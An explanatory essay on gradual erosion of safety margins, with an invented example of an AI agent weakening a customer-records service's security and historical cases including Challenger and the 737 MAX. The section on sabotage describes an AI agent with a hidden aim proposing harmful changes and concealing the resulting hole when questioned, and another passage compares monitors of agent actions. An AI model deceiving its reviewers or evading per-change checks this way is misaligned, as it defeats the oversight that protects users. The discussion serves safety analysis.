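# How small, reasonable changes can add up to an unsafe AI deployment

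## What erosion by small, reasonable changes means

A system rarely stays as it was when people tested and approved it. Its operators adjust settings, admit new users, replace parts and switch off whatever gets in the way, usually for good reasons. Over months, these changes can use up the margin for error that made the system safe, even though no single decision looks wrong on its own. Nuclear engineers were writing about this problem twenty years ago. It now applies to AI too, because companies let AI systems make such changes, often with little supervision.

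A system's room for error, or *safety margin*, is the distance between how it now runs and the point at which it fails dangerously. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls it "a fuzzy term" and divides it into two parts. The first runs from the plant's actual performance to the regulator's limit, and the second from that limit to the loss of a safety function. A plant can therefore lose margin while staying within every limit. A plant also has many margins in different units, so nobody can measure its overall margin without first building a common scale. Computer services have the same problem. Their operators measure login sessions in minutes and alarm thresholds in failed logins per hour, and no single measurement shows the combined effect.

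An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files or run commands. Definitions differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used products, required four properties: autonomy, the ability to break a broad goal into parts, direct action on the outside world, and enough generality to handle loosely worded tasks. In practice, an agent only needed to make three or more tool calls reliably on its own and have write access to a computer.

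The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines *deployment* as putting an AI system into operational use. The word also refers to the resulting whole, which is what can become unsafe: the running model with its tools, permissions and settings, the service around it, and the people who oversee it.

A *locally reasonable change* is one that looks justified given its immediate purpose and the information available at the time. A *per-change check* is a test, review or approval that judges one change at a time, such as the automatic tests before a software release or a colleague's review of an edit. Every check compares the change with a reference, which can be fixed or moving. A *fixed reference* is an approved earlier version or standard that stays the same while reviewers compare later versions with it. A *moving reference*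 is one that people update to match the latest accepted version or recent data. For example, someone who compares their weight each morning with the previous day's is using a moving reference, and can gain ten kilograms in a year without seeing a large change on any one day.

### An invented example: the customer-records service

In this invented case, an AI agent maintains a company's web service, which holds customer records, including addresses and payment details. A human engineer sees each change and the agent's reason for it, and automatic tests run before each release. Over three months the agent makes six changes, and the engineer approves them all.

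| Change | Reason at the time |
|---|---|
| Login sessions last 8 hours instead of 15 minutes | Support staff had to sign in again every quarter of an hour, often in the middle of a call |
| The alarm for failed logins goes off at 200 an hour instead of 20 | After an app update, customers' phones kept retrying old passwords, and the alarm woke engineers for nothing |
| The backup job can read every table in the database | Two new tables had been missing from the backups for weeks |
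| A security test no longer blocks releases | It failed one run in five because the test server was slow, and it had held up an urgent repair |
| The reporting page accepts connections from a partner's network addresses | A delivery firm needed the weekly order figures |
| The service keeps its logs for 7 days instead of 90 | Storage costs had doubled, and nobody had opened a log older than a week that year |

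These reasons are genuine. The eight-hour setting, for example, is an overall limit counted from login. In its digital identity guidelines, the US standards agency NIST recommends an overall limit of no more than 30 days at the lowest assurance level, so an engineer who looked up that figure would find eight hours strict. A service with payment details arguably belongs at a higher level, but the engineer is asked only about the time limit, not about which level the service needs.

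The reporting page lets its users choose which tables to include, and it fetches them through the backup job's database account, a shortcut an earlier programmer took. The security test requests every page open to outside addresses and fails if any returns customer records.

MDN's *Session management*, a reference page for web developers, explains that when a user signs in, the server creates a session ID and sends a copy to the user's browser, which includes it in every later request. Someone who steals the ID can pass as the user without learning the password.

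Malicious software infects a laptop at the delivery firm. The intruder first tries leaked passwords against the service at 100 an hour, which would have set off the old alarm within 15 minutes but doesn't set off the new one. No password works, so the intruder copies a session ID from the laptop's browser and sends requests through the laptop itself, whose address the reporting page accepts. The session stays valid for the rest of the working day, and the page can fetch every table, so the intruder copies them all. The security test had failed for this very reason on the day the partner's addresses were added, but by then a failure no longer stopped a release, and everyone blamed the slow server. Three weeks later a customer reports a suspicious phone call, but by then the logs of the theft are gone.

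The elements of this example are ordinary. *M-Trends 2026*, from the security firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), reported that intruders were harvesting session cookies, the small files in which browsers keep session IDs, and that the median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. With only seven days of logs, the record of the break-in would have been gone before discovery in at least half of those cases. The original 90 days, a standard retention period, was also a compromise, since some espionage tools stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

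### How the changes combine

Some of the six changes simply *add up*. The longer session gives a thief more time, and the shorter log retention leaves investigators with fewer records. Each reduces the margin on its own, so an engineer who reverses one restores its share. A running total would show this kind of loss and how fast it grows.

A running total would miss the interaction between the backup job's new rights and the partner's access. The wider reach of the reporting page's database account did little harm while outsiders could not open the page, and letting the partner in would have done little harm if the account could still read only a few tables. Together, the two changes expose every record. When the partner's request came in, only someone who remembered the backup change and knew about the shortcut between the page and the account could have seen the danger. The OECD Nuclear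 Energy Agency described the same problem in reactors, where the combined effect of successive design changes can exceed the sum of their individual effects and challenge the original margins while the plant meets every regulatory requirement. A 2026 commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly presents the problem as one that autonomous AI systems bring, in which "correctness no longer composes cleanly", but the reactor example suggests that the problem is older.

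Interaction can also happen inside a single task. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent told to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the database, reads customers' emails, saves a working file and sends a message that contains the raw customer data. The paper's formal definition requires every action to count as safe given its context at that moment, but the whole sequence to violate a safety property.

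One study ran an agent 357 times on simulated office and technical tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of the runs. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%. The comparison probably overstates how well the second monitor works, because much the same rules that drove it also decided what counted as a violation, and those rules could not detect whether an email's text still contained personal data. It is still believable that the second monitor did better, since a monitor without memory lacks the information it needs. The runs lasted at most 25 steps, so they provide little evidence about erosion over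 months.

Other changes *shift the standard* by which people judge the next one. Once the security test stopped blocking releases, the partner's access had one fewer check to pass. The alarm threshold could have risen less noticeably. Suppose the agent raised it in four steps, from 20 to 35, 60, 110 and finally 200, and the engineer questioned only requests that doubled a threshold. No step would be questioned, because the largest increase over the previous value, a moving reference, is 83%. Yet the final value is ten times the fixed reference of 20 that the company first approved.

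The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term *normalization of deviance* describes how a group comes to accept a departure from its standards because nothing bad has followed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists two related risks for AI systems that update themselves. In "safety-property erosion", successive updates weaken a once reliable constraint even as task performance improves. In "evaluator drift", the criteria for judging updates change. If both happen at once, the evaluation may count the loss of the constraint as progress.

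### Bad actions, sabotage and data drift

If the agent had copied the customer table to a public web page, a per-change check could have caught it, because that one edit would have been dangerous by itself. For agents that learn from experience, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts attacks, which are discrete events, with gradual deviation from intended behaviour, which happens over hundreds or thousands of interactions and produces no detectable anomaly at any single step.

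Deliberate sabotage is harder to distinguish from erosion because it can leave the same record of changes. An attacker, or an AI agent with a hidden aim, could propose the same six changes in the same order and give the same reasons. The difference is that a saboteur chooses changes for their combined effect and avoids the checks, while in honest erosion nobody has that effect in mind. This matters when the engineer asks the agent whether outsiders can now reach customer records. A competent, honest agent will look and report the hole, but a saboteur will not. A review that relies on the agent's own account may therefore catch erosion but miss sabotage.

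*Data drift* is a change in the inputs while the system stays the same. If the company's customers had multiplied by ten and the threshold had stayed at 20, the alarm would have gone off all day, and a comparison of current settings with approved ones would have shown no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a related term in its glossary, "out-of-distribution failure", in which a system fails on inputs, environments or tasks that it did not encounter in training. Data drift can also prompt a locally reasonable change, as when phones kept retrying old passwords and the agent raised the threshold in response.

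### Decisive and accumulative risk

Writers on the largest risks from AI have mostly pictured catastrophe as a single event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, kills off humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She also describes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

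Under the decisive hypothesis, one system affects everything and the damage accelerates in one direction. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many systems cause local harm that spreads through particular connections between the economy, politics and the military, and the harms slowly make each other worse. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, societies have survived the damage done by manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and lost rights, but it has weakened their institutions. When an AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, those institutions cannot cope.

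Critics can object that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a local crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would fail, since most economies recovered. She also addresses the objection that nobody could track so many small, interacting effects. She agrees that the complexity is real and argues that it calls for monitoring thresholds and early warning signs, though she concedes that such monitoring needs significant development.

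She writes about whole societies, and one eroded web service does not threaten a society, but the same structure applies. A system weakens first and then meets a trigger that it would have withstood earlier. The six changes are harder to notice than the disruptions she describes, because those hurt people as they occur, while the six changes hurt nobody until the theft.

Most documented harms from AI so far are far smaller than a catastrophe, closer in scale to a theft of customer records than to a continental blackout. Even among thefts, AI was seldom the direct cause in 2025; Kutscher attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to fundamental human and systemic failures. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information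 for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

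## How organizations wore down their safety margins: four cases

There are still few public records of harm from AI systems, but investigators have studied the slow erosion of safety margins in older industries in great detail. The four cases below come from NASA's space shuttle program, military flying, nuclear power and airliner design. The shuttle case covers two accidents, because NASA lost *Columbia* in a similar way 17 years after *Challenger*. In each case, people made a series of changes or exceptions, had a reason for every one and got it past some kind of check. All four cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can show how a margin disappears but not how often a similar series of decisions does no harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) examines what *Challenger* and the 737 MAX mean for AI companies, and makes the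 same reservation about its own cases. Engineers at NASA's contractor and at Boeing saw much of the danger in advance and said so.

### The space shuttle: Challenger, 1986, and Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Technicians assembled each booster from steel segments at the launch site, and the joints they made there were called "field joints". Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each field joint, with putty in front to keep the hot gas away from them. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither organization had expected hot gas to touch the rings,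 so the original standard was no damage.

In a 1977 test, before the first flight, the joint opened under pressure although it was designed to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved a significant problem, and the joint stayed as it was. Five later decisions used up the remaining margin.

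| Date | Decision | Reason offered | Check it passed | Margin used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Keep flying after gas eats 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Thiokol suspected holes in the putty | The next flight's readiness review, which did not discuss the damage | The standard of no damage |
| March 1983 | Waive the rule that the joint must have a backup seal | The second ring would still work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly | Sign-off by two levels of NASA management, a week before a launch | The guaranteed backup |
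| March 1984 | Accept some erosion on future flights | Erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory | Readiness reviews up to NASA headquarters | All but 0.005 inches of the tested limit |
| February 1985 | Accept hot gas getting past a primary ring | The exposure was short and there was a second ring | A readiness review, where an 18-page analysis had shrunk to one chart by the time it reached headquarters | The assumption that the primary ring always sealed in time |
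| July 1985 to January 1986 | Waive a launch constraint for six flights in a row, after a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal | A weak leak test had missed a bad ring, and the test was now stronger | Waivers by Marshall's booster manager | The calculated maximum, which the 0.171 inches of erosion on that ring had far exceeded |

The February 1985 decision relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. By then reviewers were asking whether new damage fell within the experience of earlier flights, so every flight that came back with a damaged ring widened the range of damage that reviewers could call normal the next time. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

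The size of the margin also depended on who worked it out. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the commission that the field joints had a safety factor of about two and a half. He had divided the deepest cut a ring had survived in a test (0.125 inches) by the worst erosion seen on a field joint in flight (0.053 inches). The 1984 reviews had compared the worst erosion engineers thought possible with the damage they then knew a ring could tolerate, which left a margin of about 5%.

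One harmful change was itself a safety measure. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between its two rings to check them for leaks. The putty could hold back low-pressure air by itself and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and in flight these holes focused jets of hot gas on the ring. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% when the pressure doubled to 100, and to 88% at 200. NASA also began using a different putty in 1983, after the manufacturer of the original stopped making it, so the pressure may not explain the whole increase. Thiokol and Marshall knew that the test could cause erosion, but they kept the higher pressure because they could not trust a weaker test.

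On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that it would be about 26°F at the planned launch time the next morning. They feared that the cold, stiff rubber rings would not stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F had kept contact, a ring at 75°F had lost it for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F, had left jet-black soot behind a primary ring.

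In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy replied that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, that the shuttle had flown 24 times without one, and that a limit of 53°F might delay the launch until April. Two tests at 30°F gave him some support, because an O-ring had sealed in both, although in a laboratory fixture and not in a real joint.

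Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers came back with a recommendation to launch. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always needed to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which nobody could do. Mulloy and his superior considered the matter settled and did not report it to the two officials above them in the launch decision chain. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts.

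Even the engineers' limit of 53°F could move, since it was simply the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued from a fixed limit. He understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that. Mulloy answered that the 40°F requirement applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading asinine, because the mass of propellant was so large that it would barely cool even after several hours in air at 100 below zero.

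The participants also argued over whether temperature mattered at all. They looked at the flights on which field joints had suffered damage, and these had taken place at anything from 53°F to 75°F, with no visible pattern. The flights without damage were missing from the comparison. When the commission put them back, the pattern was plain: all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

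(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. One of the twenty warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them, but leaving it out only changes the odds to about 1 in 250.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the other 23 flights to estimate how much the cold mattered. They fitted a logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

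log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

Here *p* is the chance that a given joint suffers damage at temperature *t*, and the data determine *a* and *b*. The fitted curve puts *p* at roughly 3% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. Damage to a ring does not always destroy a shuttle, so the probability of catastrophic joint failure also depends on the chances of the later failures that would have to follow. With those included, the estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, against about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 13% figure is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, but a manager would not have needed a precise figure to postpone the launch for a day.

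Listing the joint temperature and any damage for every flight would have exposed the danger. Thiokol and Marshall both had the records, but neither plotted them. NASA headquarters also had part of the warning. In August 1985 it received a briefing on the history of the erosion that was detailed enough, in the commission's view, to require action before the next flight.

After the *Challenger* accident, NASA redesigned the joint and created a new safety office, but on 1 February 2003 it lost *Columbia* and another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken the heat-resistant front edge of the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. The design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had come to treat the strikes as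 a maintenance problem to fix between missions.

The last warning came in October 2002, when a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers ordered a study but did not class the event as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. The next readiness review accepted that the tank was safe to fly, and *Columbia* took off before the study was finished. NASA already had launch photographs with evidence of how often this part of the tank had shed foam, but some earlier losses went unnoticed until the board had the photographs re-examined.

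### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to an operation that had kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area since 1991 to protect the Kurdish population. An AWACS plane, a flying radar station, was supposed to track all four. Scott Snook, an army officer and organizational scholar, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He found that over the three years of the operation, each unit had adapted the common procedures to its own work, and by 1994 the units' procedures had become incompatible. He found no equipment failure or single reckless act that could explain the shootdown.

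Few of the adaptations have a known date, because nobody proposed them as changes. The only check on them was whether daily operations continued without trouble.

Under the written rules, no aircraft could enter the zone until fighters had searched it with radar. The helicopters carried officers to meetings in Kurdish villages, often on schedules that did not match the fighters', so they regularly went in first. This was convenient and did no harm for years. But the fighter pilots still expected to be first, so they had reason to suspect any aircraft they found there.

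The helicopters' identification signals also no longer followed the plan. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers an electronic query with a code, and the operation's daily orders set one code for outside the zone and another for inside. The army crews used the outside code everywhere, apparently because nobody had made the second one clear to them. When the F-15s sent their query, they did not get the answer they expected from a friendly aircraft.

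Radio contact might still have prevented the attack, but the helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights outside the zone. The fighters used the frequency for flights inside it, in a jam-resistant mode that the helicopters' radios lacked. The AWACS controllers had grown used to helicopters vanishing from their screens behind mountains and reappearing later. One controller handled traffic on the way to the zone and another traffic inside it, and neither took clear charge of the two Black Hawks. When the F-15 pilots reported unknown contacts, nobody on the AWACS warned them. The pilots made a brief visual pass, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and fired.

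The helicopters' early entry removed the protection that the order of entry gave, and the wrong code and the separate frequencies removed two more. Any one of these protections might have saved the crews even if the others had failed, much as closing a single path would have protected the customer records in the invented example. Snook called this gradual separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

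The army crews knew which code and frequency they used, and the air force planners knew which ones the orders required. The AWACS crews could most easily compare the two, because they had the orders and their equipment could show the helicopters' codes. An exercise in which fighters tried to identify and call a friendly helicopter inside the zone would have revealed the mismatch in minutes.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

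In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a large cavity beside it. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. The reactor's high-pressure cooling water was held back only by a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to do so.

Cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reactor. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, some water can seep out through a cracked nozzle and evaporate, leaving acid on the lid that corrodes the steel under the right conditions.

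When FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, inspected the lid during a shutdown in 1998, it found acid deposits and attributed them to a leaking flange, a bolted connection above the lid. A company spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that this diagnosis had been a mistake, although some of the leakage probably did come from the flange. He added that, in the industry's experience, boric acid deposits were "not necessarily a problem". While the deposits stayed in place, nobody could see the condition of the steel underneath.

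The next sign came from the radiation monitors, which drew air from inside the containment building through filters. Workers normally changed the filters once a month, but by June 1999 the filters were clogging far more often. The company blamed the flange again and kept the monitors running by changing the filters more frequently. The measured leakage stayed below the limit in the plant's licence, so no rule required a shutdown. The plant was losing margin while it stayed within its limits, as in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's account of safety margins.

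The plant restarted after its refuelling shutdown in 2000, even though the deposits had become harder to dismiss. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reproduces a picture that the NRC's resident inspector saw at the time, showing rust and boric acid on the lid. White acid alone can come from a leak elsewhere, but rust means that steel is corroding.

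In August 2001, after inspectors found dangerous nozzle cracks at another plant, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to check their own nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling, planned for the end of March 2002, and argued that the added risk was small. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but after further talks the agency dropped the order and let the plant run until 16 February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation to the NRC by the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, attacks that decision and accuses FirstEnergy of "deliberate neglect".

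The postponement lasted about seven weeks, whereas the corrosion had probably been going on for years. The earlier decisions to explain the deposits and live with them had used up much more of the safety margin. But there is some support for the charge against the company, which agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million in a settlement with federal prosecutors. The prosecutors had evidence that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition and past inspections. So in 2001, at least, the regulator was judging a request on false information, and the case involves more than honest mistakes.

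It is less clear how close the plant came to a serious release of radiation. The NRC states in *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the consequences would have stayed within regulatory limits even if the corroded area had failed, but it acknowledges that plants' safety analyses did not explicitly cover a lid failure caused by corrosion.

The NRC's own task force concluded that the event was preventable. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* summarizes its findings that boric acid and fine particles of corroded metal had clogged the filters, and that acid had also built up on the fins of the air coolers. A simple plot of the days between filter changes would have shown a worsening problem, and the contents of the filters would have suggested that steel was corroding. The plant's staff had both pieces of evidence. The task force also found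 that the NRC, which had the picture of the rusty lid, had failed to use the information it had in its assessment of the plant.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air lost one off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines lost the other near Addis Ababa in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

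The fullest account of the 737 MAX's development is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's history of MCAS relies heavily on Boeing's emails and design documents, so any partisan bias is less of a concern for the sequence of decisions than for the judgment of who was to blame.

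In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. To save time, it put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so the engines had to go higher and further forward, and this position tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. The MCAS software pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

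The first version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It acted only when speed, angle of attack and G-force were all high, which almost never happens on a passenger flight.

In November 2012, Boeing tested in a simulator what would happen if MCAS switched on by mistake. One pilot responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing kept the lower rating of "hazardous" because, based on guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it expected trained pilots to recognize the problem in about four seconds. At that rating, the software did not need a second sensor, so the four-second assumption also justified relying on one.

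In June 2013, a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older function called speed trim. They feared that presenting it as new would mean "greater certification and training impact". A colleague who did certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan. The description was technically accurate, but it made the regulator less likely to examine MCAS closely. Unlike the engineer in the invented example, who gave honest approvals, the group chose its wording to get a lighter check.

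The largest change came on 30 March 2016. Test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing's engineers proposed using MCAS there as well. The program's leaders approved a version that could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. The software could no longer require a high G-force at low speed, so a false reading from one sensor was now enough to activate it. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

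That June, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, apart from the risk that a pilot fighting the software could gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. At a review meeting on 22 June, the group raised the angle at which MCAS switched on and decided that no further flight tests were necessary. The group also discussed a false sensor reading. Although MCAS had become four times as powerful less than three months earlier, the group concluded that other systems would react too and that the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison".

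Each approval dealt with a real problem, but nobody used the new figures to reassess the hazard rating. The House committee cites an international panel of aviation authorities, which found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS's use at low speed. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about the wider operating range and that FAA staff had watched the software operate in test flights. After the first crash, the FAA's own draft review found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no violation of the rules.

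The assumption about pilots was also wrong. US accident investigators found that Boeing had never tested how crews would respond when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and several seemingly unrelated alarms at once. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

Boeing's engineers repeatedly revised their internal specification for MCAS. The July 2015 version gave the maximum movement as 0.6 degrees, and the March 2016 version gave it as 2.5. Both recorded the ten-second reaction and its catastrophic outcome in almost the same words, and both kept the rating of "hazardous". Anyone who compared them would have seen that the software had become more powerful but the analysis had not changed. Boeing could find no record of having shared these documents with the FAA. Even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had approved the redesign, had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor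 or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing also had its own fixed reference, the version of MCAS it had already built for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

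## Why careful people drift toward danger, and whether AI systems would

Most of the people in these four cases were competent, and many cared about safety. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to explain how such people can still use up a safety margin. They agree that ordinary work is enough to do it, but disagree about what drives the drift and why nobody notices it.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

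In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described an influential model in which work moves around inside three boundaries. The organization goes out of business if work crosses the economic boundary, the staff cannot keep up if it crosses the workload boundary, and an accident can follow if it crosses the boundary of safe performance.

Every job leaves people some freedom in how to do it, and they constantly try small variations. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles. But managers favour the cheaper ones and workers favour those that save effort, so the work gradually moves away from the economic and workload boundaries and toward an accident.

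Rasmussen gave no equation for this, but a simple one shows why even a weak pressure matters. Suppose each change moves the system by a random amount, typically *s* units in either direction, and also costs *b* units of safety margin on average. After *n* changes:

average loss of margin = bn

typical random movement = s√n

With *b* = 0.5 and *s* = 5, the random part of a single change is ten times as large as the pressure, so nobody could see the pressure in one change. After 100 changes, the average loss and the typical random movement are both 50 units. After 400 changes, the average loss is 200 units and the typical random movement is only 100. A system that started with a margin of 100 units would, on average, have lost all of it after 200 changes.

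The calculation assumes that nobody counteracts the drift. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns do, but only while they last. He also doubted that a wider margin would help much, since people tend to adapt and use it up. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. That advice is hard to follow because the boundary in a complex system is fuzzy and can move, as the online course page *Rasmussen and practical drift* points out.

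Layers of protection make the boundary even harder to see. When a worker bypasses one safeguard, nothing happens, because the others still hold. Whether the bypass is safe depends on what people in other departments have done to their safeguards, and the worker usually cannot tell. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Overloaded trucks, excess passengers and added equipment had reduced the ship's stability, while a transfer to a different port and pressure to save time had changed how the crew docked. The people responsible for these things worked separately, each trying to run one part of the business efficiently. Rasmussen believed that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other mistake would very likely have caused an accident later. Nobody can check that claim for a single ship, but it explains why he thought it pointless to look only at the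 last person who made a mistake.

### Vaughan's account of conformity

Rasmussen's model does not specify what people near the boundary believe they are doing. In *Theorizing disaster*, Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts that she began studying *Challenger* in 1986 with the theory that competition and scarce money had pushed NASA's managers to break rules. In the project's thirteenth month, she examined three of the most controversial violations in the presidential commission's report and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

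The waived launch constraint is one example. Members of the commission thought that a constraint should have stopped the launches and that the booster manager had ignored it. According to Vaughan, a constraint at NASA called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review. Similarly, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" in the booster documents. Vaughan found the phrase in the documents for other shuttle parts too. NASA had decided before the first flight that some risk would always remain, and it required engineers to judge whether they could accept it.

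Her explanation combines three processes. She calls the first the *production of culture*. Engineers treated new damage to an O-ring as a warning, analysed it and then reclassified it as acceptable. The next successful flight turned their decision into a precedent. The engineers who opposed the last launch had produced these analyses themselves.

They continued because of the *culture of production*, in which managers and engineers had learned to treat compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of engineering. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on joints, because an expensive booster sank if its parachute failed, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings", which cost little.

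*Structural secrecy* explains why nobody else stepped in. Everyone knew about the damage, but the way NASA divided up and passed on information hid how serious it was. Several undamaged flights might follow a repair, which suggested the repair had worked. Frequent damage came to seem routine. Reviews also lost detail and contradictory data as they moved up the organization.

Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, read her draft and complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since a theory of why everyone conformed has trouble explaining people who objected. Her conclusion also fits Davis-Besse and Boeing less well, because some employees there misled the regulator or chose their words to avoid its attention. The *Columbia* investigation seems to confirm her theory,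 but it was not an independent test because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the accident report, according to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

### Practical drift and drift into failure

Snook explains the Black Hawk shootdown as practical drift, in which units come to follow their own local versions of the written rules. This can happen without people learning to accept a warning sign, and it depends less on pressure to save money. The local versions do no harm while the units have little to do with one another, and each uneventful day makes them seem more legitimate. They become dangerous when the units suddenly depend on one another and each expects the others to follow the written rules. Snook's model therefore includes both how far practices have moved from the written rules and how closely the units depend on each other.

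In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker focuses mainly on how the parts of a system interact. He argues that drift into failure makes up a large share of the remaining risk in aerospace, and that investigators cannot understand it with models designed to find a broken part. In a complex system, every part can work as intended and every decision can make sense to the person making it, while the combination becomes dangerous.

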